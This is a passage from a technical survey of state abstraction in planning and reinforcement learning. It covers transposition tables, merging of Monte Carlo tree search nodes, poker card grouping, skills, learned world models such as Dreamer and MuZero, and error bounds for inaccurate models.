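An agent that searches ahead can also reach the same situation many times. On an open grid with four moves, the number of possible move sequences grows far faster with their length than the number of cells they lead to.

| Steps | Sequences of moves | Possible end cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 36 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 121 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 441 |

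A transposition table lets a program avoid repeating a search when different orders of moves lead to the same position. Chess programs have used these tables since the 1960s. After evaluating a position, the program stores the result under a key computed from the position. If it reaches the same position again with the same number of steps left to search, it looks up the result. For ten steps on the grid, the full search tree has about 1.4 million nodes, while the table needs 506 entries, one for each reachable cell at each depth.

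This merging is exact as long as the key contains everything that affects the future. In chess, the key needs more than the arrangement of the pieces, because the right to castle depends on whether the king has moved, and a player can claim a draw when a position occurs three times. If the program leaves such facts out of the key, it will sometimes look up the wrong value.

### Merging nodes during Monte Carlo tree search

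A transposition table merges only identical positions, and in a random environment with many variables the same state seldom comes up twice. Several methods therefore also merge similar ones, usually within Monte Carlo tree search. This algorithm builds a tree from the current state by running many simulated rollouts. In each rollout, it goes down the tree by taking the action with the highest score

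average return + C √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree the algorithm adds a new node, estimates its value, typically by playing on at random, and updates the averages along the path.

Most nodes get few visits, so their average returns are unreliable. If returns are 0 or 1 with equal chance, an average over 10 visits has a standard error of 0.16. Pooling eight equivalent nodes with 10 visits each reduces this to 0.056 without more simulations.

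*Time-critical and confidence-based abstraction dropping methods* (2025) traces how search methods began to find such groups automatically. A 2014 method, later named AS-UCT, was the first to do so while the search was running. It treated all partly explored nodes at the same depth as equivalent until it found differences, because they would otherwise never match. ASAP-UCT (2015) also merged state-action pairs, even when the states themselves differed. Its successor, OGA-UCT, updates the groups only for nodes that the search visits often, which saves time and keeps the groups current as the tree grows.

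These methods compare nodes using the two conditions of bisimulation, but only on outcomes the search has sampled. After ten simulated attempts to brake on a dry road, there is a 60 per cent chance that none has failed, in which case the tree has no node for a car still rolling towards the line. According to the same paper, such missing outcomes are the only source of error in the basic method.

In very random environments, a strict comparison finds few matches. One variant, pruned OGA, therefore ignores some outcomes when it compares actions, and others accept small differences in rewards or probabilities. These looser comparisons group actions that are not quite equivalent. If two actions available at the same node fall into one group, they share their statistics and always have the same score, so the search picks between them at random. For example, if braking gently and braking hard are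 in the same group, the search may learn that braking is right but never learn how hard to brake. Schmöcker, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2025) say in *Investigating Intra-Abstraction Policies For Non-exact Abstraction Algorithms* that earlier work had overlooked this problem. They tested other rules for breaking such ties, and several did better than random choice in most environments and settings.

Slightly wrong groups also start to hurt the search as it goes on, just as the merged estimate for wet and dry roads became worse than separate estimates once there were enough records. The paper on abstraction dropping therefore studies when to abandon the groups. *Grouping Nodes With Known Value Differences* (2025) avoids the problem by grouping actions whose values differ by a known amount. If two actions lead to the same position but one earns an extra reward of 1, their values differ by exactly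 1, so the search can correct for the difference and pool their results without losing accuracy.

Any gain from merging should also exceed the gain from grouping states arbitrarily. *Discovering State Equivalences in UCT Search Trees By Action Pruning* (2025) includes, as a control, a version of OGA-UCT that groups states at random.

### Poker hands

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards. Three shared cards follow, then a fourth, then a fifth. The players bet after the first deal and again each time shared cards are added. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ possible situations, and in most of them a player can't see the opponent's cards.

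Some situations can be merged without loss. In Texas hold'em poker, before any shared cards appear, the ace and king of spades are worth the same as the ace and king of hearts, and treating suits as interchangeable reduces 1,326 starting hands to 169. Later rounds have too many hands even after this step, so Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, also merged hands in the last two rounds that were similar but not equivalent, such as a king-high and a queen-high flush.

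| Betting round | Combinations of cards | After merging suits | Groups in Libratus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,326 | 169 | 169 |
| 2 | 26 million | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| 3 | 1.2 billion | 55 million | 2.5 million |
| 4 | 56 billion | 2.4 billion | 1.25 million |

A group in the last round contains about 1,900 hands on average. The last round also has fewer groups than the one before, so the program loses some distinctions it made one round earlier.

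Kevin Waugh and colleagues showed in 2009 that finer groups can give a weaker player. They used Leduc hold'em, a game with a six-card deck, which is small enough to calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win from any strategy. In several cases, distinguishing more hands or allowing more bet sizes produced a strategy that lost more to a perfect opponent.

This can happen because the program solves a game in which the opponent's hands are also grouped. Suppose that a coarse grouping of the player's hands leaves the player with only a cautious plan, which breaks even against the grouped opponent and loses at most 1 chip per hand to a perfect one. A finer grouping lets the player pick out certain weak hands and bluff with them. The grouped opponent can't distinguish its middling hands from its poor ones and folds them all, so the bluff wins 1 chip per hand and the program chooses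 it. A real opponent calls with the middling hands, and the bluff loses 5 chips per hand.

Waugh and colleagues also proved that refining a player's groups can't make its strategy worse in this way if the opponent in the model sees its actual cards. Solving a game with an ungrouped opponent takes much more computation, but Michael Johanson and colleagues found a practical way to do it in 2012. With the same groups, the resulting strategies lost far less to a perfect opponent than strategies from a game where both players' cards were grouped.

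The poker program Libratus grouped cards only to prepare an overall strategy. When play reached the third round, it solved the rest of the hand again without grouping cards. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. That result doesn't show how good the groups were, because Libratus had stopped using them by the time the largest bets were made.

### Treating a skill as one step

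Agents can also merge many time steps into one. A driver, for example, plans to "turn left at the lights" without planning each small movement of the wheel. In reinforcement learning, such a skill is called an option. It consists of the states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it ends.

Planning with options, which are skills that can last several steps, greatly shortens the search. With three actions, there are 3.5 billion possible sequences of 20 steps, but with three skills that last five steps each, there are 81. To evaluate a skill, the planner needs the discounted reward the agent collects while the skill runs, the places where the skill can end and how long it takes. The duration matters because the value of what follows is multiplied by γ for each step, so at γ = 0.95, a 20-step skill multiplies that value by 0.36.

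Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues (2008), in *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions*, build skills and groups of states together. Their problems share a map and differ only in the goal, as they can for characters in a video game. The algorithm puts a few neighbouring states into each cluster and searches for skills that lead reliably from anywhere in one cluster to the next, at about the same cost from every starting state. It then groups the clusters into larger ones, and so on. The agent plans a route at the top level, refines it level by level, and uses a separate policy for the last stretch to the goal. On sample problems, this was about a hundred times faster than a leading exact solver and gave near-optimal solutions.

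The error bound has one term for merging states and another for replacing actions with skills. We can interpret one factor in the second term as how much longer the agent would take to reach the goal if, each time it entered a cluster, it were moved to a random state there. This delay is small on an open square but can be very large if a cluster has states on both sides of a wall.

Skills also change which states the planner can merge. In 2024 Rafael Rodriguez-Sanchez and George Konidaris gave conditions under which an agent can plan by simulating skills in an abstract model and lose only a bounded amount of value. The abstract state must be enough to predict, at least approximately, which skills the agent can start and where they lead. It can leave out anything that matters only while a skill is running.

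*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, from November 2026, defines this exactly. Two histories belong in the same group if the agent can start the same skills from both, and if each skill has the same expected reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each group from either history. If the only skills are single actions, this is ordinary bisimulation. The paper proves that an optimal plan over the groups is also optimal among all plans that use the given skills, though a plan that uses other behaviour may be better.

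The paper also proves that a grouping that is valid for a set of skills stays valid if the agent joins them into longer ones. Longer skills may therefore allow coarser groups, and never require finer ones. To use coarser groups, the agent has to give up the short skills, because the conditions apply to every available skill. If the planner can still choose single actions, it needs all the distinctions they require.

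Suppose the car at the crossing has a skill, "stop at the line", that detects whether the road is wet and starts braking at the best distance. Its expected cost is 2.75 on a dry road and 4.48 on a wet one. Because the costs differ, the exact definition still separates the two roads. But merging them would put the skill's expected cost off by less than 1, whereas merging them for single actions put the expected penalty for braking one unit from the line off by 22.5. A planner choosing a route through the town could therefore safely ignore the weather.

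The paper's experiments are consistent with this. On simulated navigation tasks, the planner's state held less information as the skills got longer, mostly because it no longer recorded details of the robot's own body. On a harder set of navigation and manipulation tasks, the method had the second-best average rank in a comparison with six model-free methods. Learned models had previously been weak at long-horizon planning on such tasks.

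Skills also save effort when the state is hidden. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) compares learned skills with an agent that trains a neural network to produce an approximate information state. In RockSample, where a robot has to find out which rocks are worth collecting, the skills took 1,000 example runs and about 18 minutes to learn, while the network took 20,000 runs and an hour and a half. In a version of Pac-Man with limited vision, the skills made planning faster, but neither they nor handwritten rules helped the agent play better.

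## Learning the model and the abstraction from raw observations

The crossing example came with a list of six variables, and the methods so far have mostly grouped situations that somebody had already described with such variables. An agent with a camera receives only pixels. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and the agent hardly ever sees the same image twice, so it can't count transitions between images.

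Agents therefore use a neural network called an encoder to turn each image, usually together with a summary of earlier ones, into a much shorter vector called the latent state. A second network, the dynamics model, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The encoder serves as the abstraction φ, because the agent treats two images as one state if the encoder gives them the same vector.

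The encoder learns which images to merge by reducing a loss, a formula chosen by researchers that gives a large number when the networks' predictions are bad. Training adjusts the networks in many small steps to reduce this number. The encoder can discard any information that doesn't help, so the choice of what the networks must predict determines what the agent will ignore.

### Reconstructing the image

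The cautious approach is to train the latent state to keep all the information in the image. Another network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the latent state, and the loss measures how much the result differs from the original. The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer series. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) described the third version, DreamerV3, and was published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

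DreamerV3's latent state has two parts. The vector h is a memory, and the vector z holds what the newest image adds to it. The world model has six components:

- a sequence model, which updates the memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁);
- an encoder, which gives a distribution q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) after seeing the image xₜ;
- a dynamics predictor, which gives a distribution p(zₜ | hₜ) without seeing the image;
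- a decoder, a reward predictor and a predictor of whether the episode continues, which all work from hₜ and zₜ.

The dynamics predictor lets the agent simulate rollouts. These contain no images to encode, so the predictor supplies the latent state z that the encoder would otherwise produce.

The loss for each step is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

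L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

L_pred is large when the model gives a low probability to the actual image xₜ, reward rₜ or continuation cₜ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the encoder's distribution q differs from the prediction p. The notation sg means training treats the enclosed quantity as fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the prediction towards the encoder's output, while L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder's output towards something easier to predict.

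Suppose the dynamics predictor gives a probability of 0.1 to a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van. If the next image shows one and the encoder records it with certainty, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3. If nobody appears, it is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.1, which the formula replaces with 1. Since 1 is a constant, training does not reduce the divergence further. Without this floor, known as free bits, the encoder could bring both divergences to zero by recording nothing, because an empty record is perfectly predictable.

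Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. It draws stored sequences and adjusts the six components to reduce the loss.
3. Starting from the latent states in those sequences, it simulates up to 16 steps with its current policy.
4. It improves the policy and a value network on the simulated rewards, without using the decoder.

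Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms on more than 150 tasks. It was also the first agent to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a hand-designed series of easier tasks. This took 100 million steps, or nine days on one graphics processor. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues tested which part of the loss mattered most by stopping either the image signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on the image signal.

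The drawback of an image loss is that it weights things by how many pixels they cover. A distant traffic light might cover 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a small image and the shopfronts 2,000. If the latent state has no room for both and the contrast is similar, leaving out the shopfronts adds 500 times as much loss as leaving out the light. Reconstruction therefore merges images that look alike, even if the right action differs between them. *MuDreamer* (2024), which tries to do without reconstruction, describes the problem as having to pass all the information in the observation through the model's hidden state.

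### Busy backgrounds

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, measured how this affects an agent. They trained the original Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run against a plain background and against a distracting video. For each background, they tried world models with half, one and two times the original number of parameters.

Model size made little difference on the plain background, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for the task. All three models did much worse on the busy background, where the larger ones outperformed the smaller ones. The video doesn't make the cheetah's legs harder to control, so Fu and colleagues concluded that the background was taking up the extra capacity. They measured performance, not the contents of the latent state, but it is hard to think of another reason why size would matter only with the video.

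Dreamer's loss already includes a reward prediction, and that was not enough to prevent this. Predicting only rewards would leave out too much. If a simulated humanoid earns points for moving forward, a model needs only the body's centre of mass to predict the reward, but choosing the next movement may require the position of every limb.

Fu and colleagues' own method, task informed abstraction, trains two world models side by side, with latent states s⁺ for the task and s⁻ for distractions. Together they maximise

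ln q(o | s⁺, s⁻) + ln q(r | s⁺) − λ max ln q(r | s⁻)

along with the usual terms for predicting the next latent state and a term that makes s⁻ reconstruct as much as it can alone. Here o is the image. The first part asks the two models to rebuild the image jointly, and the second asks s⁺ to predict the reward. The third trains a predictor to guess the reward from s⁻ as well as possible, then adjusts s⁻ so that it fails. Details with no bearing on the reward can then settle in s⁻, and the agent uses only s⁺ when it learns its policy.

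This did considerably better than existing methods on many control tasks with distracting videos. It assumes that distractions and relevant things change independently, like leaves flickering in the wind and cars on the road. The separation also depends on the immediate reward, which may not reflect what will matter later. At the crossing, every action costs 1 until the car is close to the line, so for most of the approach the reward doesn't help the model learn to put the wet sheen of the road in s⁺.

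The 2021 experiment used a version of Dreamer that is now several generations old. Those early versions needed a different weight on L_rep for each kind of environment, high for three-dimensional scenes full of irrelevant detail and low for games in which a single pixel can matter. DreamerV3 removed the need for this tuning by combining free bits with a small fixed weight. It matched a specially tuned algorithm on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with random levels and visual distractions.

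### Reconstruction with a much larger model

Dreamer 4, the latest Dreamer, handles irrelevant detail mostly by having enough capacity to model it. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it two billion parameters, compared with 12 to 400 million for DreamerV3, and trained it in three phases on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play.

1. A network called a tokenizer learns to compress video frames and rebuild them, often with many patches of the image missing. Its loss is the squared pixel error plus 0.2 times a measure of how different two images look to a trained vision network. Hafner and colleagues then freeze the tokenizer and train the dynamics model on the compressed frames z. They mix each frame with random noise, z̃ = (1 − τ) × noise + τ z, and the model has to recover the clean frame from the noisy one, the earlier frames and the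 actions. The basic loss is ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the model's guess. A further term teaches the model to take large steps from noise to image, so that it needs 4 steps per frame instead of 64.
2. The model learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards as well.
3. The policy practises inside the model, whose main network stays fixed.

The tokenizer's loss doesn't include rewards, so rewards don't affect what it discards. An advantage of this is that most of the training videos don't need to record which keys the player pressed. Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video and still got 85 per cent of the gain in pixel accuracy that labels for all the videos would bring. When they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, the model also learned to respond to actions in two other worlds, filled with lava or black towers, which it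 had seen only in unlabelled videos, and it achieved 76 per cent of the gain there.

Human players tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model of Minecraft, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14. They completed 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to fill in large structures that the player had never built. The Dreamer 4 agent was the first to find diamonds after learning only from recordings, though it did so in only 0.7 per cent of its hour-long games. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step towards diamonds, in 29 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for an agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3.

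Dreamer 4 still loses some details that matter. Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and the items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change into others. Inventory icons cover few pixels but show what the player has available to build with, so this may be another case of the traffic-light problem. Murphy adds that the larger model is slower to simulate with than its predecessors, but accurate enough to train a policy on simulated experience alone.

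### Predicting only rewards, values and actions

A designer can instead drop the image from the loss altogether. MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, has three networks:

z⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

(rᵏ, zᵏ) = g(zᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(zᵏ)

The representation network h turns the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics network g predicts a reward and the next latent state, and the prediction network f gives a probability pᵏ for each action and a value vᵏ. Training takes the following steps:

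1. The agent plays, choosing each action with a Monte Carlo tree search through its own model.
2. It takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes the first position, and runs g forward K steps with the actions that it actually took.
3. For each step it adds up three errors, L = Σ [ ℓ(reward) + ℓ(value) + ℓ(policy) ].
4. It adjusts all three networks together to reduce the sum.

The target for the predicted reward is the reward received. The target for the policy is the share of the search's simulations that started with each action, so if 40 of 50 started with braking, the target for braking is 0.8. The target for the value is the discounted sum of the next n real rewards, plus γⁿ times the search's estimate of the value n steps later.

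MuZero learned its model and equalled its predecessor AlphaZero, which planned with the true rules of the game, at Go, chess and shogi. It scored 713,387 in the Atari game Alien, compared with 6,371 for a human player. DreamerV3 has since beaten MuZero across the standard Atari games with a fraction of the computation.

No part of this loss requires zᵏ to resemble the real situation after k steps. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model does have to get right. For a policy π and any function v that gives each state a number, let

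T_π v(s) = average reward in the next step + γ × average of v over the next states

which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if T_π v comes out the same in both, for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Suppose the car is two units from a red light on a wet road, γ = 0.95, and we ignore the cost of delay. If the car brakes, it either stops, with probability 0.80 and value 0, or rolls to one unit away, with probability 0.20 and value −60. Under the true dynamics, braking is worth 0.95 × 0.20 × (−60) = −11.4. A model that predicts with certainty a non-existent state worth −12 gives the same result, 0.95 × (−12) = −11.4, so it is value equivalent for this policy and this value function.

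Adding policies and functions narrows the choice of models slowly. Once the backgrounds are removed, a transition model of the crossing has 1,917,600 free numbers. By Grimm and colleagues' formula, requiring the model to be right for every policy and for ten independent value functions fixes at least 21,600 of them, about 1 per cent. It takes 800 independent functions to rule out every model but the true one.

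One can train such a model directly by minimising Σ ‖T_π v − T̃_π v‖, where the sum is over the chosen policies and functions and T̃ uses the learned model. Grimm and colleagues compared this with the conventional approach of choosing the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. They tested models of limited capacity on a navigation task, a game of catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited.

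If the set contains *all* functions, however, only a perfect model qualifies, and it must predict even the shopfronts. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that each policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment. A model of the crossing may then shuffle the shopfronts at random or never change them. The paper proves that the best policy in such a model is also best in the real environment, provided the model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy. This requirement is close to the earlier criterion of merging states that have the same Q-values under every policy.

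They also proved that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in this sense, so when the loss is small, the model's values are nearly correct for the policies in the training data. Those are a tiny fraction of all policies, since the crossing has 3⁸⁰⁰ deterministic policies alone. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out a single policy can invalidate the guarantee if that policy is the best one.

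### What MuZero's model learns

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far the guarantee holds. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence earned.

The model's error was close to zero when predicting one or two steps ahead under the agent's own policy, but grew steadily over the 5 or 10 steps used in training. He and colleagues also checked all possible short sequences of actions and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later.

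MuZero's learned models were weakest when the agent was looking for ways to improve on its current behavior, which is when an agent needs a model most. Searching the learned model without guidance from the policy network failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. He et al. suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving its value and policy networks a better representation. They tested three fairly simple environments without randomness, so the result may not apply to every use of MuZero.

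Rewards and values also provide little information to learn from. At the crossing, a car that hasn't yet reached the line gets the same reward of −1 at every step, so it can learn almost nothing about brakes from the reward. The value targets carry more information, but they depend on the network's own earlier estimates, which Fu and colleagues consider an unstable basis for learning. According to He and colleagues, losses with a richer signal might generalise better when data are scarce. EfficientZero had already added such a loss in 2021, training MuZero's latent state to match the encoding of the next real observation. When DreamerV3 came out, EfficientZero held the best results on 26 Atari games with two hours of play per game.

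### Predicting the next latent state

A latent-prediction loss compares the dynamics model's output with the encoding of what really came next:

L = ‖ F(φ(oₜ), aₜ) − φ(oₜ₊₁) ‖²

The encoder doesn't have to keep details that can't be predicted, such as the exact movement of leaves. But the loss is zero if φ gives every image the same vector and F always returns that vector, even though this representation is useless. Researchers call this representation collapse, and it is the neural network equivalent of putting all states in one group. In a milder form, all the vectors shrink by the same factor. Halving them cuts the loss to a quarter without improving the predictions.

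TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang published in 2023, prevents collapse by keeping MuZero's kind of targets alongside the latent one. It encodes the first observation of a short recorded stretch, runs the dynamics model forward three steps with the recorded actions, and at each step minimises

c₁ ‖ ẑ − sg(φ(o)) ‖² + c₂ ℓ(reward) + c₃ ℓ(Q-value)

where ẑ is the predicted latent state and o the real observation at that step. An encoder that merged everything could predict neither rewards nor Q-values. Because of sg, the encoder can't reduce the first term by making its targets easier. TD-MPC2 also divides the latent vector into groups of eight numbers and makes each group positive with a sum of 1, which stops the vectors from shrinking or growing.

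The encoder merges states that have similar rewards, Q-values and next latent states, which is roughly the condition for bisimulation, applied to the agent's experience. When rewards are rare, little prevents the encoder from collapsing distinct states together. In *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a similar latent model and outperformed TD-MPC2 at every size they compared, up to 340 million parameters. They mainly changed how the agent turns the model into a policy.

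If the recordings contain no rewards, something else has to prevent collapse. One remedy is to predict the action from two successive latent states, which is impossible if all latent states are equal. Fu and colleagues argue that this captures only what the agent directly controls. For example, when a robot's arm pushes an object, the method easily finds the arm but may miss the object. At the crossing, it would keep the car's speed but could lose the pedestrian. Another remedy, used by DINO-WM, is to take a vision encoder already trained on other images and keep it fixed. This encoder can't collapse, but it keeps whatever was useful in its original training, whether or not the agent needs it.

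*LeWorldModel* (2026) trains the encoder and the dynamics model together from images, without rewards, reconstruction or a frozen network. As Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, its loss has only two terms:

L = ‖ F(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ ‖² + λ SIGReg(z)

SIGReg, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun proposed in 2025, is a penalty that measures how far the latent vectors in a batch are from a standard multivariate normal distribution. It projects the vectors onto many random directions and checks how the values are distributed along each one. The penalty is high if all the vectors are the same, because each projection then has only a single value. Shrinking the vectors also raises the penalty.

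Zhang and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel and tested it on four simulated tasks, giving it an image of the desired outcome. The table shows how often it succeeded within the allowed steps, over 150 attempts per task.

| Task | Random actions | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 2% | 91% |
| Reaching a point with a jointed arm | 12% | 85% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 5% | 87% |
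| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 42% | 67% |

The cube result is less impressive than it looks, since random actions already succeed in 42 per cent of attempts. Zhang and colleagues raised the cube result to 94 per cent, and the average over the four tasks from 83 to 93 per cent, by making the prediction linear in the latent state for any given action and training it on five-step rollouts.

The bell-shaped distribution makes the latent state use all its dimensions but doesn't determine what they record. If every dimension must have the same spread, the loss is lowest when they record whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose the light changes with probability 0.05 in each step. If one dimension records its colour as +1 or −1, the best prediction still has an average squared error of 0.19. On a real street, the shopfronts pass in a fixed order as the car moves, so a dimension that tracks them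 has an error close to zero. If the latent state has room for only one of the two, the loss is lower when it tracks the shopfronts. A dimension that tracked an advertising screen showing random noise would have an error of 1, so the screen would be dropped first. The method can therefore filter out noise, but not irrelevant patterns that are easy to predict.

### Matching distances to a bisimulation metric

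Bisimulation would ignore the shopfronts whether or not they were predictable, because they never affect a reward. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2021), Amy Zhang and colleagues made this the training target. They wanted the distance between two latent vectors to equal the bisimulation distance between the two situations. For two recorded transitions i and j, the loss for the encoder is

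( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²

Here ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors, P̂ᵢ is the dynamics model's predicted distribution for the latent state after transition i, and W is the Wasserstein distance. Training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions and pair them at random.
2. For each pair, compute the difference in reward and the distance between the predicted next states. The predictions are bell-shaped, and for those W has a simple formula.
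3. Adjust the encoder so that the latent vectors are that far apart, and train the dynamics model on what really happened.
4. Update the policy on the latent states with an ordinary model-free method.

This method uses the model only to measure distances, not to plan. In simulated robot tasks with videos playing in the background, it did better than agents that reconstruct the image.

The loss uses only the actions the agent took, so the distances the encoder is trained to match change whenever the policy does.

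Random rewards cause a less obvious problem. Two images of a car one unit from a red light on a dry road have a true distance of zero if they differ only in the shopfronts. If the car brakes in both, it runs the light with probability 0.05 each time, so the two recorded rewards differ by 300 with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The average recorded difference is 28.5, and the loss is smallest when the encoder puts the images that far apart. To do this, the encoder has to represent the shopfronts, which the training target was meant to make it ignore. The problem doesn't arise in the robot tasks, where the reward is a fixed function of the state and the action.

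If rewards are rare, the encoder can collapse, because while every recorded reward is the same, giving all images one vector makes the loss exactly zero. Mete Kemertas and Tristan Aumentado-Armstrong analysed this failure in 2021, and proposed limiting the size of the latent vectors and adding rewards for exploration. Fu and colleagues argue more generally that bisimulation captures too little because its only signal is reward. I think this is fair of training but not of the exact metric, which separates wet from dry roads many steps before the line. A network has to learn this distinction by working backwards from the few transitions in which the penalty occurred.

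Few current agents rely on this loss alone. Recent work tends to combine the idea with other targets or change what the agent compares, as the November 2026 work on bisimulation over skills does.

### Starting from objects

All these methods try to find relevant features in pixels. An agent given a list of objects could skip that step. GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025) studied how much this would help in *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*.

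Their agent sees a list of items, each with an attribute: a potion, for example, may be lying in the world, under the player's feet or in the inventory. Its actions are skills that try to give one item a new attribute, such as "get the potion into the inventory". With five items and three attributes there are 3⁵ = 243 possible lists and 15 such skills. An ordinary world model would have to predict a distribution over the 243 lists. Theirs predicts a single number, the probability q that the attempt succeeds:

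next list = the list with the intended change, with probability q; otherwise the same list as before

The agent trains by trying skills, recording which attempts worked, and fitting q to the results. During exploration, it plans towards combinations of list and skill that it has rarely tried. To reach a goal later, it looks for the sequence of skills most likely to succeed.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on crafting games and on MiniHack, a set of dungeon games that are hard to explore. To separate the benefit of the abstraction from that of the model, they gave DreamerV3 and PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, the same lists and skills. PPO needed up to about 10 million steps, DreamerV3 needed a few hundred thousand, and the new method needed roughly a tenth as many as DreamerV3. Several agents without the abstraction still did poorly on MiniHack after 50 million steps. The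 lists and skills therefore made the games solvable for all three methods, and the simpler prediction target further reduced the steps needed about tenfold.

The object-level model was also easier to reuse. After 200,000 steps of exploration without rewards in a practice world, it could learn new MiniHack games quickly. DreamerV3, after the same kind of preparation, earned no meaningful reward within the steps allowed.

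These results don't show that an agent can find the right objects by itself. In the main experiments, GX-Chen and colleagues supplied both the lists and the skills. They also trained a network to produce the lists, but they used correctly labelled examples and left discovering objects without labels to future work.

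## Planning with an inaccurate model

Every learned model has errors, and the agent has to plan despite them. How much these errors hurt performance depends on their size, but just as much on how far ahead the agent simulates and how extensively it searches for the plan with the highest predicted return.

### What a model error can cost

In 2002 Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its value in the real environment. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model's reward for any state and action is off by at most ε_R, and that its next-state probabilities are off by at most ε_T, summed over all next states. Then the two values differ by at most

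ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The bound on the error from merging states had the same form, because a merged problem is one kind of inaccurate model.

To prove the lemma, let D be the largest difference between the two values in any state. The next reward adds at most ε_R to the error. A summed difference of ε_T means the model puts ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, since it must take from some states whatever it adds to others. Two states can differ in value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so these misplaced transitions add at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)). The model's values for the next states are also off by up to D, which discounting reduces to γD. So D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the bound. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) is squared in the ε_T term because a wrong transition can happen at any step and can affect all the steps after it.

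Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this proof counts too much. It misplaces another ε_T/2 of the total probability at every step. With ε_T = 0.02 that is 1 per cent per step, so after 200 steps the proof has misplaced 200 per cent of the probability. In fact only the part that is still in the right place can go astray. After t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ of the probability is still there, which is 13 per cent after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr let the misplaced part lose a full reward of 1 at each step and the rest lose only ε_R. Adding up these discounted losses gives

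1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The table compares the two bounds for a model with no reward error and ε_T = 0.02.

| γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.80 | 3.19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The two bounds nearly agree when errors are small and horizons are short. At γ = 0.999, the old bound allows an error ten times the largest possible value.

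The new bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the following example reaches it. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. At γ = 0.99, the starting state's value is 100 in the real environment and 50.25 in the model. The model error has the same effect as lowering γ to 0.9801, which shortens the agent's effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

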